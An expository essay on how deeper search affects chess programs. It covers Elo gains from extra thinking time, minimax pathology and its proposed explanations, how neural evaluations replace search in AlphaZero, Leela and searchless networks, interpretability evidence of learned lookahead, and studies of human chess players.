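Chess programs treat estimated scores as exact values when they pass them up the search tree. The same error undermines deep search in P-games, yet Zuckerman and colleagues note that searching deeper has almost always made chess programs stronger.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting half. A 30-point lead gives an expected score of 54%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

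### Gains from more time

*The New Chess World Champion*, an essay from about 2015, says that people ten years earlier credited each doubling of hardware speed with 50 rating points, but that the figure was by then closer to 30. At 50 points per doubling, hardware that doubles in speed every two years would add 450 points over the 18 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The essay adds that better algorithms also contributed, so the rise in ratings over that period doesn't measure the value of search alone.

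Testers can measure the effect of deeper search more cleanly by giving an engine more time and changing nothing else. The figures below come from two forum threads, *Elo points gain from doubling time* on the engine Komodo and *Doubling of time control*, and from the Stockfish project's test data, reproduced in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023).

| Test | Time before the doubling | Gain in Elo |
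|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Very fast ("bullet") games | 95 |
| Komodo | 15 seconds a move | 65 |
| 2016 thread | Shortest time tested | 144 |
| 2016 thread | Twice that time | 133 |
| Stockfish | Short test games | about 146 |
| Stockfish | 60 seconds a game plus 0.6 a move | about 100 |

The Stockfish figures are extrapolations. The project found that a 1% increase in speed was worth 2.10 points in short games and 1.43 in longer ones, and doubling the speed takes about 70 such increases. Each increase is probably worth a little less than the one before, so the true gains may be smaller.

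The tests used different engines and conditions, so comparing one with another is unwise. But within each pair, doubling the thinking time helps less when the engine already has more time.

The gain from each extra ply also shrinks with depth. In another thread, *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a participant fitted the gain from one more ply at depth *D* as 551 × *D*^(−0.724) for the engine Fruit and 681 × *D*^(−0.903) for Houdini. Between depths 6 and 12, the fitted gain falls from 151 to 91 Elo points for Fruit and from 135 to 72 for Houdini.

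Part of the decline comes from the Elo scale. Strong engines draw more often, and draws pull the score towards 50%. Suppose the engine with more time wins three games for every one it loses. If a fifth of all games are draws, it scores 70%, a lead of 147 Elo points. If four fifths are draws, it scores 55%, a lead of only 35 points, even though its ratio of wins to losses is the same. According to a participant in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the gains shrink much less when testers leave draws out of the calculation.

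Some decline would remain on any scale, because an engine that already finds the best move in most positions leaves fewer moves for extra search to correct.

Stockfish's tests also show that an engine plays worse when it spends part of its search on questions that don't affect its move. In "MultiPV" mode, it works out several of the best moves, with the expected continuation after each. *Useful data*, a copy of the project's results for Stockfish 15.1, reports that in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, the engine's rating drops by 97 points when it works out two moves, 157 when it works out three, and 235 when it works out five. Learning exactly how good the second-best move is therefore weakens the engine about as much as halving its thinking time.

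### Similar neighbours

In 1980 Don Beal found that passing values up the tree in a simple model of minimax made errors slightly more likely. He had hoped to show that it made them less likely, and he called the result "disappointing", as Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko (2005) recount in *Bias and Pathology in Minimax Search*. In 1982, a paper by Beal and another by Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams both attributed the increase in errors to the assumption that the values of neighbouring positions are independent. In real games, positions one move apart tend to have similar values.

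The most widely accepted explanation is probably still that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. If White is a rook ahead in a quiet position, for example, most of White's moves keep the win. In the two-move game, deeper search soon made White's choices almost perfect when each won position later in the game had two winning moves, but steadily worsened them when each had only one. Won positions with two winning moves are more common when neighbouring positions have similar values. Beal tested the explanation by adding positions whose successors all have the same value, and Nau tested it with N-games. In both cases, the pathology of deeper search leading to worse choices went away.

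Günther Schrüfer found a more exact condition for a model in which each position has *b* moves and the number of winning moves varies. He showed that errors shrink with depth if the probability of having exactly one winning move is below 1/*b* (described in Levene and Fenner, 2001, *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*). With thirty moves per position, as in chess, fewer than one position in thirty would have to have exactly one winning move to meet this condition. Chess may well fail to meet it, since a player who has to recapture a piece often has only one good move. If so, other features of the game must also be helping.

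Simulations can vary similarity while holding everything else fixed, as Tavčar (2012) did in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search* for games with one player, who always picks the highest value. He built trees with no similarity by giving the final positions random values in random order, and trees with the greatest similarity by sorting the values first, so that positions on neighbouring branches had nearly equal values. He mixed the two kinds of tree for the settings in between. He also varied the number of moves from 2 to 10 and the number of distinct scores from 2 to 300, and generated 10,000 trees for each combination.

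Similarity mattered most. Deeper search made decisions worse in most of the independent trees, but in the most similar trees this problem largely disappeared, and having more moves no longer did noticeable harm. Tavčar saw the same trend when he compared depth-1 and depth-5 searches in randomly generated mazes. These problems have no opponent, so they support the explanation for chess only indirectly.

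Chess also has many transpositions, in which the same moves in a different order lead to the same position. Nau found that a pathological class of games stopped being pathological when he changed it so that players could reach the same position by more than one path. Nau and colleagues later treated this as another case of similarity, since two positions that share many successors can't easily have very different values.

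### Traps

Judea Pearl proposed that chess avoids pathology, where searching deeper makes decisions worse, because it has traps, or moves that end the game abruptly. When the search reaches a checkmate, it has an exact value instead of an estimate.

The unforgiving two-move game gives a rough idea of how many traps this would take. When the evaluation function's error rate is small, every two plies of search approximately double it. Now suppose that a share *t* of the positions at each ply are finished games. Only the others can pass errors up, so two plies multiply the error rate by about

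2 × (1 − *t*)².

This is less than 1 when *t* is above 0.29. If about 30% of the positions at every ply were finished games, deeper search would reduce the errors even in this game.

In chess, far fewer than 30% of the positions in a search are checkmate or stalemate, so traps in the strict sense can't be the whole explanation. The argument is stronger if it includes blunders such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it without loss. The game continues after such a blunder, but even a formula that counts pieces will seldom be wrong about who is winning. Such positions come up constantly in a search that examines every legal move. Bratko and Gams similarly argued that minimax reduces error if the program can reliably evaluate enough of the positions at a given depth.

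A related proposal is that evaluations become more accurate as the search gets closer to the end of the game. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) concluded that a lower probability of error at greater depth is enough to remove pathology, without any other special properties of the tree. But the improvement has to be large enough. In the unforgiving two-move game, the evaluation function's error rate would have to halve every two plies just to cancel the doubling. In P-games, evaluations become much more accurate towards the end, yet deeper search still made decisions worse until it had almost reached the last move.

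### Quiet positions and the horizon effect

Chess programs follow Shannon's advice to play out captures and other forcing moves before applying the evaluation function, a procedure called quiescence search.

Without quiescence search, even a deep search would end some lines halfway through an exchange. It would score some of these lines far too high, and minimax would tend to pick one of them.

Kaindl and Scheucher (1992), in *Reasons for the effects of bounded look-ahead search*, studied a series of models with different definitions of a quiet position, none of which relied on the rules of a particular game. The more realistic the definition, the more the model behaved like real chess programs, which benefit from searching deeper. This happened even when evaluations didn't improve towards the end of the game and no position had an exact score. So traps can help a program, but they aren't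 necessary for deeper search to help. In single-agent problems, by contrast, looking ahead helped only if the estimates became more accurate with depth.

Quiescence search doesn't catch every delayed loss. Suppose Black can attack White's trapped bishop on the second ply and take it on the fourth. A four-ply search finds that White will lose the bishop. But White can first give up a pawn with check, which Black has to answer by taking the pawn. Black's attack on the bishop now comes on the fourth ply and the capture on the sixth, beyond the search limit. The search counts only the pawn as lost, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop too.

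Programmers call this the *horizon effect*. Here a six-ply search would find the delayed loss, unless White had another forcing move to postpone it again. Levene and Fenner point out that searching deeper can therefore make a good move look worse compared with a bad one, even though a still deeper search would rank the good move higher again. A test that adds only one or two plies in a particular position may record this as harm from lookahead.

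### Evaluations with many values

Most early models allowed only two scores, one for a win and one for a loss. Shannon's formula scores positions in tenths of a point, so it can distinguish between two moves that both look winning. Researchers call the number of distinct scores the *granularity* of an evaluation function.

Bratko and Gams, and also Pearl, compared coarse and fine evaluation functions and concluded that having more values didn't prevent pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. Scheucher and Kaindl later ran simulations in which having more values did prevent it, and errors fell sharply as the search deepened.

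A fine scale can fail because of the same arithmetic that lies behind Nau's theorem on ties. In the earlier example, each position had five moves, and minimax raised the share of positions with the top score from 30% to 98% over six plies. The same calculation applies to any level on a finer scale. Suppose 30% of the positions at the edge of the search score at least 0.6, and 20% score at least 0.7. After six plies, 98% of the scores that minimax passes up the tree are at least 0.6. The share that are at least 0.7 falls to 14% after two plies, 4% after four and 0.02% after six. Nearly every move then scores between 0.6 and 0.7, so the program has to choose by small differences that errors can easily reverse.

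This calculation assumes that the positions are independent. When neighbouring positions are similar, a good move leads to a set of positions that score well, so its score stays distinct from those of other moves. In Tavčar's trees, the number of distinct scores needed to avoid pathology rose with the number of moves and fell as neighbouring positions became more similar. The early and later studies may both have been right about the trees they examined.

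### Errors that leave the order unchanged

A deeper search can make scores less accurate and still choose better moves. If the true values of two moves are 0.6 and 0.5, and the search scores them 0.9 and 0.8, it still picks the better move even though both scores are 0.3 too high.

Sadikov and colleagues found that in the endgame of king and rook against king, deeper search could move scores further from the true values while improving decisions. They explained this by a bias that affects all the positions at the edge of the search to a similar degree, which leaves the order of the moves mostly unchanged. Beal's disappointing result concerned the accuracy of scores, whereas Nau measured the accuracy of decisions, and only the accuracy of decisions affects how well a program plays.

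Minimax itself produces a bias of this kind. Suppose White has five moves of equal value, and the evaluation function's errors follow a bell curve. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high. If every position at that depth gives White five equal moves, the positions' scores are all too high by the same average amount, so the bias doesn't affect the comparison between them.

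King and rook against king is one of the simplest endgames, and the side with the rook is nearly always winning. In a middlegame, the bias could vary more between positions. For example, with ten equal moves instead of five, the highest score is 1.54 standard deviations too high, so minimax overrates positions that give White more choice, an error that is useful in chess.

### Random numbers in place of an evaluation

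Beal and Smith (1994), in *Random Evaluations in Chess*, removed all chess knowledge from the evaluation function. Their program gave each position at the edge of the search a random number and then applied minimax as usual. It played at random with a one-ply search, but its strength rose rapidly as the search deepened.

Minimax on random numbers still finds checkmates, which have exact values, so its moves are not entirely random. To isolate the effect of the random numbers, Beal and Smith used an opponent that searched to the same depth and recognised the same checkmates but scored every unfinished position as zero, breaking ties at random. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, the program recognised stalemates and a few endings without enough material to mate, but ignored the fifty-move and repetition rules. If a game reached 200 moves, which rarely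 happened, the side with more material won.

The random numbers help because the highest of many tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the best of *n* is on average *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two moves and 0.97 for thirty. Positions that give White more moves therefore tend to get higher scores when White is choosing. When Black is choosing the lowest score, the score tends to be higher if Black has fewer moves.

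Suppose a two-ply search compares two White moves, one that leaves Black 20 replies and another that leaves 30. The program gives random scores to all 50 resulting positions, so the lowest score is equally likely to belong to any of them. White rejects the move that allows the lowest-scoring position, and 60% of the time that is the move with 30 replies. White therefore chooses the more restrictive move 60% of the time. If the more restrictive move is a check that leaves only three replies, White chooses it over the 30-reply move 30 times in 33, or 91% of the time.

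Levene and Fenner proved a general version for any depth, assuming that after a given move all positions at the same level have the same number of moves. One move *dominates* another if it gives Black no more moves and White no fewer at every later level of the search. The program is then at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and strictly more likely if the number of moves differs at any level.

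Having more moves in chess goes with things that help a player win. Queens and rooks have more moves than pawns, and pieces in the centre usually have more than pieces in a corner. Levene and Fenner cite an analysis by Hartmann that found a strong correlation between players' freedom of movement and the share of games they had won. Shannon had put this knowledge into his formula by hand, as a tenth of a point for each legal move, whereas Beal and Smith's program got a version of it from the rules through search alone.

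Random numbers also improved a program that counted material. In a second experiment, Beal and Smith added a random number worth less than a pawn to each position's material score. With a five-ply search, this program scored 63% against one that used only material. When both programs played out captures before counting material, the score rose to 97%. One likely reason is that, without this step, a program can miscount an exchange by several pawns, enough to outweigh the effect of the random number.

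In Kaindl and Beal's *An Answer* (1994), an exchange of letters, Beal predicted the same benefit in essentially all games that people like to play. He qualified this for Go, where the legal moves are roughly the empty points on the board. These are the same for both players, so random scores should reveal little. Beal expected the effect to return if the evaluation also counted captured stones, but he hadn't tried it. He also thought random scores might do better in very deep searches than counting the legal moves at the last ply, because random scores reflect the number of moves at every depth.

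Beal later went further, claiming in a proposition published with his thesis, *The nature of minimax search* (1999), that minimax search on any numbers is better than random play. This can't be true of all numbers. If a function scored White's best positions lowest, White would choose moves that lead towards defeat, and a deeper search might only make White do so more consistently. Random numbers avoid this problem because they favour neither good nor bad positions, so the number of available moves determines which positions the search prefers.

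Searching deeper isn't certain to help, even when the scores are random numbers. Levene and Fenner needed stronger assumptions to prove that it does. Every move must be either good or bad, good moves must still give White enough extra choices and Black enough fewer at deeper levels, the random scores must have a wide enough range, and the search must deepen by at least two plies. They think these conditions are a reasonable approximation for many games, though most games won't satisfy them everywhere.

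If every position had the same number of moves, random scores would give every move the same chance of selection at any depth, apart from the effect of finished games. The models in which Nau proved pathology have this uniform shape. Levene and Fenner suspect that this uniformity is one cause of the pathology, and cite a result that trees stop being pathological when the number of moves varies randomly according to a geometric distribution. A chess position may have one legal move or several dozen, so the shape of its tree contains information that a uniform tree lacks.

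### How much pathology is left

Nau and colleagues combined several of these explanations in a 2010 study. They generated artificial game trees and varied the number of moves, the similarity of neighbouring positions and the number of distinct scores the evaluation function could give. They measured pathology by dividing the share of correct decisions at one depth by the share at the next, so a figure above 1 means that the extra ply made decisions worse. For example, a fall from 90% to 86% gives 90/86, or about 1.05. Pathology was more likely and more severe with more moves, less similarity and fewer distinct scores.

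Researchers then looked for pathology in real games. In two chess endgames, where tables of exact values show which moves are correct, deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological. In the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame, 19.7% were. Kalah, modified to make the experiments easier, was the first real game to show pathology consistently throughout play, as long as each position had enough moves.

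These results show that pathology also occurs in games that weren't invented to produce it. They are consistent with the engine matches, because an Elo gain is an average over whole games. An engine that searches another ply can choose worse moves in one position out of fifteen and still win more games if the extra ply improves enough of its other decisions.

The endgame percentages may not apply to the rest of chess. Middlegame positions usually have more legal moves, which makes pathology more likely, but modern evaluation functions have many distinct scores, which makes it less likely. Nobody can repeat the measurement in the same way for middlegame positions, because no table gives their exact values.

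## How much lookahead can a better evaluation replace?

A chess program can use computing power to search during a game or to improve its evaluation function beforehand, which helps in every game. A program with exact values for every position would not need to search, and one that always searched to the end of the game would not need an evaluation function. In 1997 Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer studied this trade-off in chess, checkers and Othello. They placed real programs between these extremes and argued that extra search brings diminishing returns.

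Programmers at that time still wrote most of an evaluation function by hand, as Shannon had. Today they mostly use neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters from examples, so more computing power can now improve the evaluation as well as deepen the search.

### An exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes and saved copies of them during training. He then had some of the copies trained on the 9×9 board play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

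A program trained ten times as much could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. If it originally needed 512 positions per move, it would then need about 34, and only two or three after another tenfold increase in training. At this rate, about 200 times the original training would replace the whole search, leaving one position, the fewest the program can evaluate per move.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. Ten times the training adds nine times the original training computation, but it removes fourteen fifteenths of the search on every move. The extra training therefore reduces total computation once the program would otherwise have used more than about ten times that original amount on search.

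Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could so easily replace each other, since he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play. A search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve choices across all the positions the program might meet.

Hex on a 9×9 board is also far simpler than chess. The best networks matched a program that plays perfectly, and training one to that level took just under three hours on a single graphics card. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. Chess programs are nowhere near perfect play, so we can't tell from the Hex results whether training could replace all of their search.

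### How AlphaZero turns search into evaluation

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates how the game will end. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, learns in the same way. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

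1. In each position, run a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy suggests which moves to explore, and the value scores the positions that the search reaches.
2. Record what share of the search's visits each move received, and play the move with the most.
3. At the end of the game, record the result.
4. Adjust the network so that its policy comes closer to the recorded shares and its value comes closer to the result.
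5. Play more games with the adjusted network, and repeat.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search explores A first, finds a strong reply to it, and turns to B. Out of 100 visits, A gets 20, B gets 75 and C gets 5. Training then moves the policy towards 20%, 75% and 5%. In a similar position, the network will then favour B without any search, and a new search can start by looking for problems with B.

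The value output instead learns from the results of finished games, so information about wins and losses gradually reaches earlier positions. This is a rough form of backward induction that covers only positions that arise in play and similar ones.

The cycle takes a lot of computation because the search typically needs hundreds of network evaluations for each position, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). But the program does this computation during training, and afterwards the network can choose a move after a single evaluation.

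*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much strength AlphaZero and Leela lose without their usual search. It compared three versions of each program. The first used only the policy. The second used the value output to score the position after each legal move, which is a one-ply search. The third was the normal program with 400 simulations per move.

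| Program | Policy only | Value, one ply | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The figures are Elo ratings from a single tournament. Leela's network with a one-ply search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better evaluation replaced nearly all of AlphaZero's search. Leela still gained 440 points when it searched too, almost as much as AlphaZero's 478, so in this comparison a much better evaluation hardly reduced the benefit of searching.

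Monroe and colleagues replaced an older Leela network with a new one of about the same size. Without search, the new network was 278 points stronger when playing from its policy and 298 points stronger when playing from its values. With search, the gain was a little over 100 points. Search probably already gave the old engine some of what the new network added. Draws between strong engines may also exaggerate the difference between the gains with and without search.

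### A network trained on Stockfish's values

In a paper first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to put as much of an engine's search as possible into a network. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. Labelling all 15.3 billion moves this way would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

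They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a given move in a given position. To play, the program computes a prediction for each legal move and plays the one with the highest value. The network thus approximates a table that stores a value for every move in every position.

The network couldn't have played this well by memorising positions. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles started from a position in the training data, and the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles.

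On Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against human players, within the site's grandmaster range. In 228 games played almost entirely against other programs, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two ratings may not be comparable, because the two groups of players rarely meet. They also suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

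Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think that calling such networks "grandmaster" overstates their strength. They point out that online ratings are much higher than in-person tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

In the researchers' own tournament, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that produced its training data was rated 2711. With that difference, the network would score about 9% on average against that version of Stockfish, which was weaker than normal because it had to spend the same time on every legal move, however bad. When Stockfish could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, about the same total time, it was rated 2935.

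Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. For a small network, improving the labels by giving Stockfish up to ten times as long to produce them left the share of puzzles solved about the same. At that size, the limit seems to have been how much of the search the network could learn.

What the network learned from each search mattered more. In another test, the researchers trained three small networks on the same number of examples. The two that learned the values of positions or moves finished about 250 points ahead of the one that learned only which move Stockfish preferred. Much of the difference may arise because the best move alone doesn't show how much worse the other moves were.

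The program also used some search during play. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves fell into the highest category of winning chances, so the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When the network gave its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the researchers had Stockfish check them and, if its evaluations agreed, choose among them.

So the network still depends on lookahead, but most of it happened before the game. It also learned its values from normal chess. *Chess960* uses the usual pieces but shuffles their starting places on the back row. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the network's play drops towards amateur level in that version. The size of the drop is uncertain because the rating the paper quotes for normal chess, 2750, matches none of the original figures. A network's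 estimates may be poor in unfamiliar positions, where a search can still apply the rules.

### The strongest networks without search

As of October 2026, the strongest published network that plays without search appears to be Chessformer, the new 191-million-parameter Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested. They trained it on games that an earlier Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move, so its skill also comes from search.

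The table compares it with the DeepMind network and two engines that search. Monroe and colleagues set the DeepMind network's rating at 2299 to match the earlier tournament, but the opponents differed, so ratings from the two tournaments are only roughly comparable.

| Player | Search during play | Elo | Puzzles solved | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network | None | 2299 | 94.2% | Monroe and colleagues |
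| Chessformer, policy | None | 2374 | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Chessformer, value | One ply | 2466 | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Earlier Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% | Ruoss and colleagues |

Chessformer's policy is stronger than the DeepMind network and uses less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. But even with one ply of search, it is almost 400 points below the earlier Leela with 400 simulations.

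*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings for two engines that use search, 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from an April 2026 list of computer opponents. Subtracting a network's Lichess rating from these figures would not give the value of search, because the scales are different.

Chessformer learned to copy the results of a search, which may not be the best way to prepare it to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by training it further on games against itself, with no tree search. After each move, they compared the network's estimate of the position with its estimate one ply later. The two would agree if the values were exact and play were optimal. If the later estimate was better for the player who had just moved, training made that move more likely.

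The best version gained about 17 Elo points, give or take 8, but it was picked from many, so some of the gain is probably luck. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but was 258 Elo points weaker in games. Puzzle scores evidently aren't a reliable measure of how much search a network has replaced.

Forced checkmates show more directly what a search would add. Chessformer solved 99.9% of positions with a mate in one, 98.8% with a mate in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A position counted as solved only if the network chose a correct move at every turn, so part of the decline comes from having more chances to go wrong, but the first moves also get harder. If the mates in four that arise after a correct first move are as hard as the mates in four it was tested on, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (0.580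 / 0.772). An exhaustive nine-ply search would find all of these mates.

Search can also be a poor substitute for a better network. *CHSM8* (2026) tested ChessLFM, a network that can play with or without its own search. The search raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 but took about 30 times as long per move, a gain of roughly 60 points for each doubling of time. The smallest DeepMind network, with 9 million parameters, reached 2403 in the same test without search, and took 8 milliseconds per move compared with 759 for ChessLFM with search.

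### Do these networks look ahead internally?

A network might play well without a separate search because it works out future moves within its own calculations. A better evaluation would then replace one kind of lookahead with another. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for lookahead inside a Leela network with 109 million parameters.

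The network processes a position in 15 stages, called layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these numbers at every layer. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should help it choose the knight move. The researchers tested this in three ways.

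*Activation patching* replaces some of the network's internal numbers with numbers from another run. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where it preferred a different move, then copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where White's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The average fall was 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

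*Ablation* removes part of the network. One attention head often carried information from the second move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, stopping the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the second move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

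A *probe* is a small model that tries to read information from a network's internal numbers. The researchers' probe identified White's second move 92% of the time. A similar probe on a network with random parameters found the move's destination only 15% of the time.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer solutions. He found signs of the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh plies), though the probe was much less accurate for the seventh. He also studied 609 puzzles with more than one good line. Altering squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it was evaluating both.

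But a network that had only memorised patterns could produce many of the same results. Suppose its training included thousands of positions in which a knight sacrifice on g6 opens the way for mate on h4. It could recognise the pattern and suggest the knight move without working out any of the positions in between. The rook's square would be part of the pattern, so patching that square would disrupt the choice, and a probe could learn to read the rook move from the pattern.

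The heads that follow particular pieces are evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because they apply the same piece movements on many boards. The results for the opponent's replies are harder to explain as search, because minimax depends on those replies, and neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that the squares of the replies had a comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They also chose unusually tactical positions, and their results were weaker when the opponent didn't capture on the square of the first move.

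The experiments therefore give good evidence that the network uses information about later moves, but they don't show that it generates positions, estimates their values and passes the results back. One test would be to give the network tactical combinations unlike any in its training data, where a general method should still work but stored patterns should fail.

Any internal lookahead also has a fixed limit. The network puts every position through the same 15 layers, whether the right move is obvious or depends on a long combination. A program with a separate search can spend longer on positions where further analysis is likely to change the move.

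### Right moves that the network discards

A network can compute the right move in an earlier layer and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues determined which move the same Leela network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the correct move and the final layer didn't.

The tests for lookahead gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network still contained information about later moves. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Adjusting its internal numbers to weaken its preference for safe play led it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

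Removing the later layers would make the network weaker overall. It rated 1670 when it stopped one layer early and 2268 when it used every layer. A preference for safety is presumably useful in most positions, though it fails when a sacrifice works.

A very small search would have caught most of these errors without any improvement to the network. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two would have been enough to reject the wrong move.

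Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found an even simpler error in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the error to the weight the network put on defensive considerations around one of White's pawns. A one-ply search would have found the checkmate.

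### The Newton-step account

Gundawar and colleagues offer a general explanation for why one step of search can improve an evaluation so much. It comes from coauthor Dimitri Bertsekas's work on Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can start with 1.5, average it with 2/1.5 to get 1.4167, and repeat the step to get 1.414216. The error falls from 0.086 to 0.0025 and then to 0.000002.

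The exact values of chess positions also solve an equation, the Bellman equation, and an evaluation function is a guess at the solution. On Bertsekas's account, choosing a move by looking one step ahead is like taking one Newton step from that guess. Let V be the exact value of a position, E the estimate, and W the result that a player achieves by looking one step ahead with E. Then

(W − V) / (E − V) → 0 as E → V.

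As the estimates improve, the player's losses therefore shrink faster than the errors in the estimates. Search gains less in absolute terms but removes a growing share of the remaining error.

A chess position has an exact value of 0, 0.5 or 1, so moves of different value differ by at least 0.5. If every estimate were off by less than 0.25, a player looking one ply ahead would always choose a best move, even if none of its estimates were exact.

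Real evaluations aren't that accurate, so the theory can't predict how much a particular engine will gain. It also assumes that the player carries out the first step exactly, considering every legal move, and knows how the opponent will reply.

Gundawar and colleagues tested the idea with existing engines. For each legal move, their program uses one engine to predict the opponent's reply and another to evaluate the resulting position. It then plays the move with the best evaluation. With Stockfish in both roles, the program beat Stockfish overwhelmingly when the engines had little time and by smaller margins when they had more. A version that evaluated the position after each legal move, without predicting a reply, also improved on the original engine, but by less. Looking several steps ahead did somewhat better than looking one step ahead.

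The program occasionally made serious mistakes because it considered only one reply to each move. If the predicted reply is weak, a losing move can look good. The engine that predicts replies therefore has to play at least as well as the real opponent.

The evaluations in this test came from engines that had already searched, so they were far stronger than a network's first estimate, and another step of lookahead still improved them. But the program used much more computation than the original engine. With 30 legal moves, it runs an engine about 60 times for each move it plays. Running them in parallel reduces the waiting time to about twice that of a single run, but the total computation stays the same. A fairer comparison would give the original engine 60 times as much computation, which would also make it considerably stronger.

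## Do human players look ahead when it pays?

Good moves often come to a strong human player's mind before any calculation, much as a trained network can suggest moves without search. People also look ahead, but they examine far fewer positions than an engine does, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose. Psychologists began by asking how much of a master's strength comes from looking ahead at all.

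### Recognition or calculation

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which chess players thought aloud while choosing a move. World-class players turned to the promising moves much sooner than weaker experts did, though they didn't consider many more moves. De Groot wrote that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Stronger players were also better at rebuilding a position from memory after a brief look.

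William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test in 1973 and added scrambled positions, many of them illegal. Players rebuilt real positions better than scrambled ones, so general memory couldn't explain their skill. Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, together with the moves that usually go with them. In a chess program's terms, the chunks supply both a policy and an evaluation function. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued instead that skill depends on search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate the positions reached.

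Limiting thinking time can test the two views, since recognition takes seconds and calculation takes longer. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once. His results were only slightly below his tournament standard, and they concluded that his skill came mostly from recognition. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet later gave Kasparov's median performance as 2682 Elo, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points. Results that vary this much give only a rough idea of how much the lack of time weakened his play.

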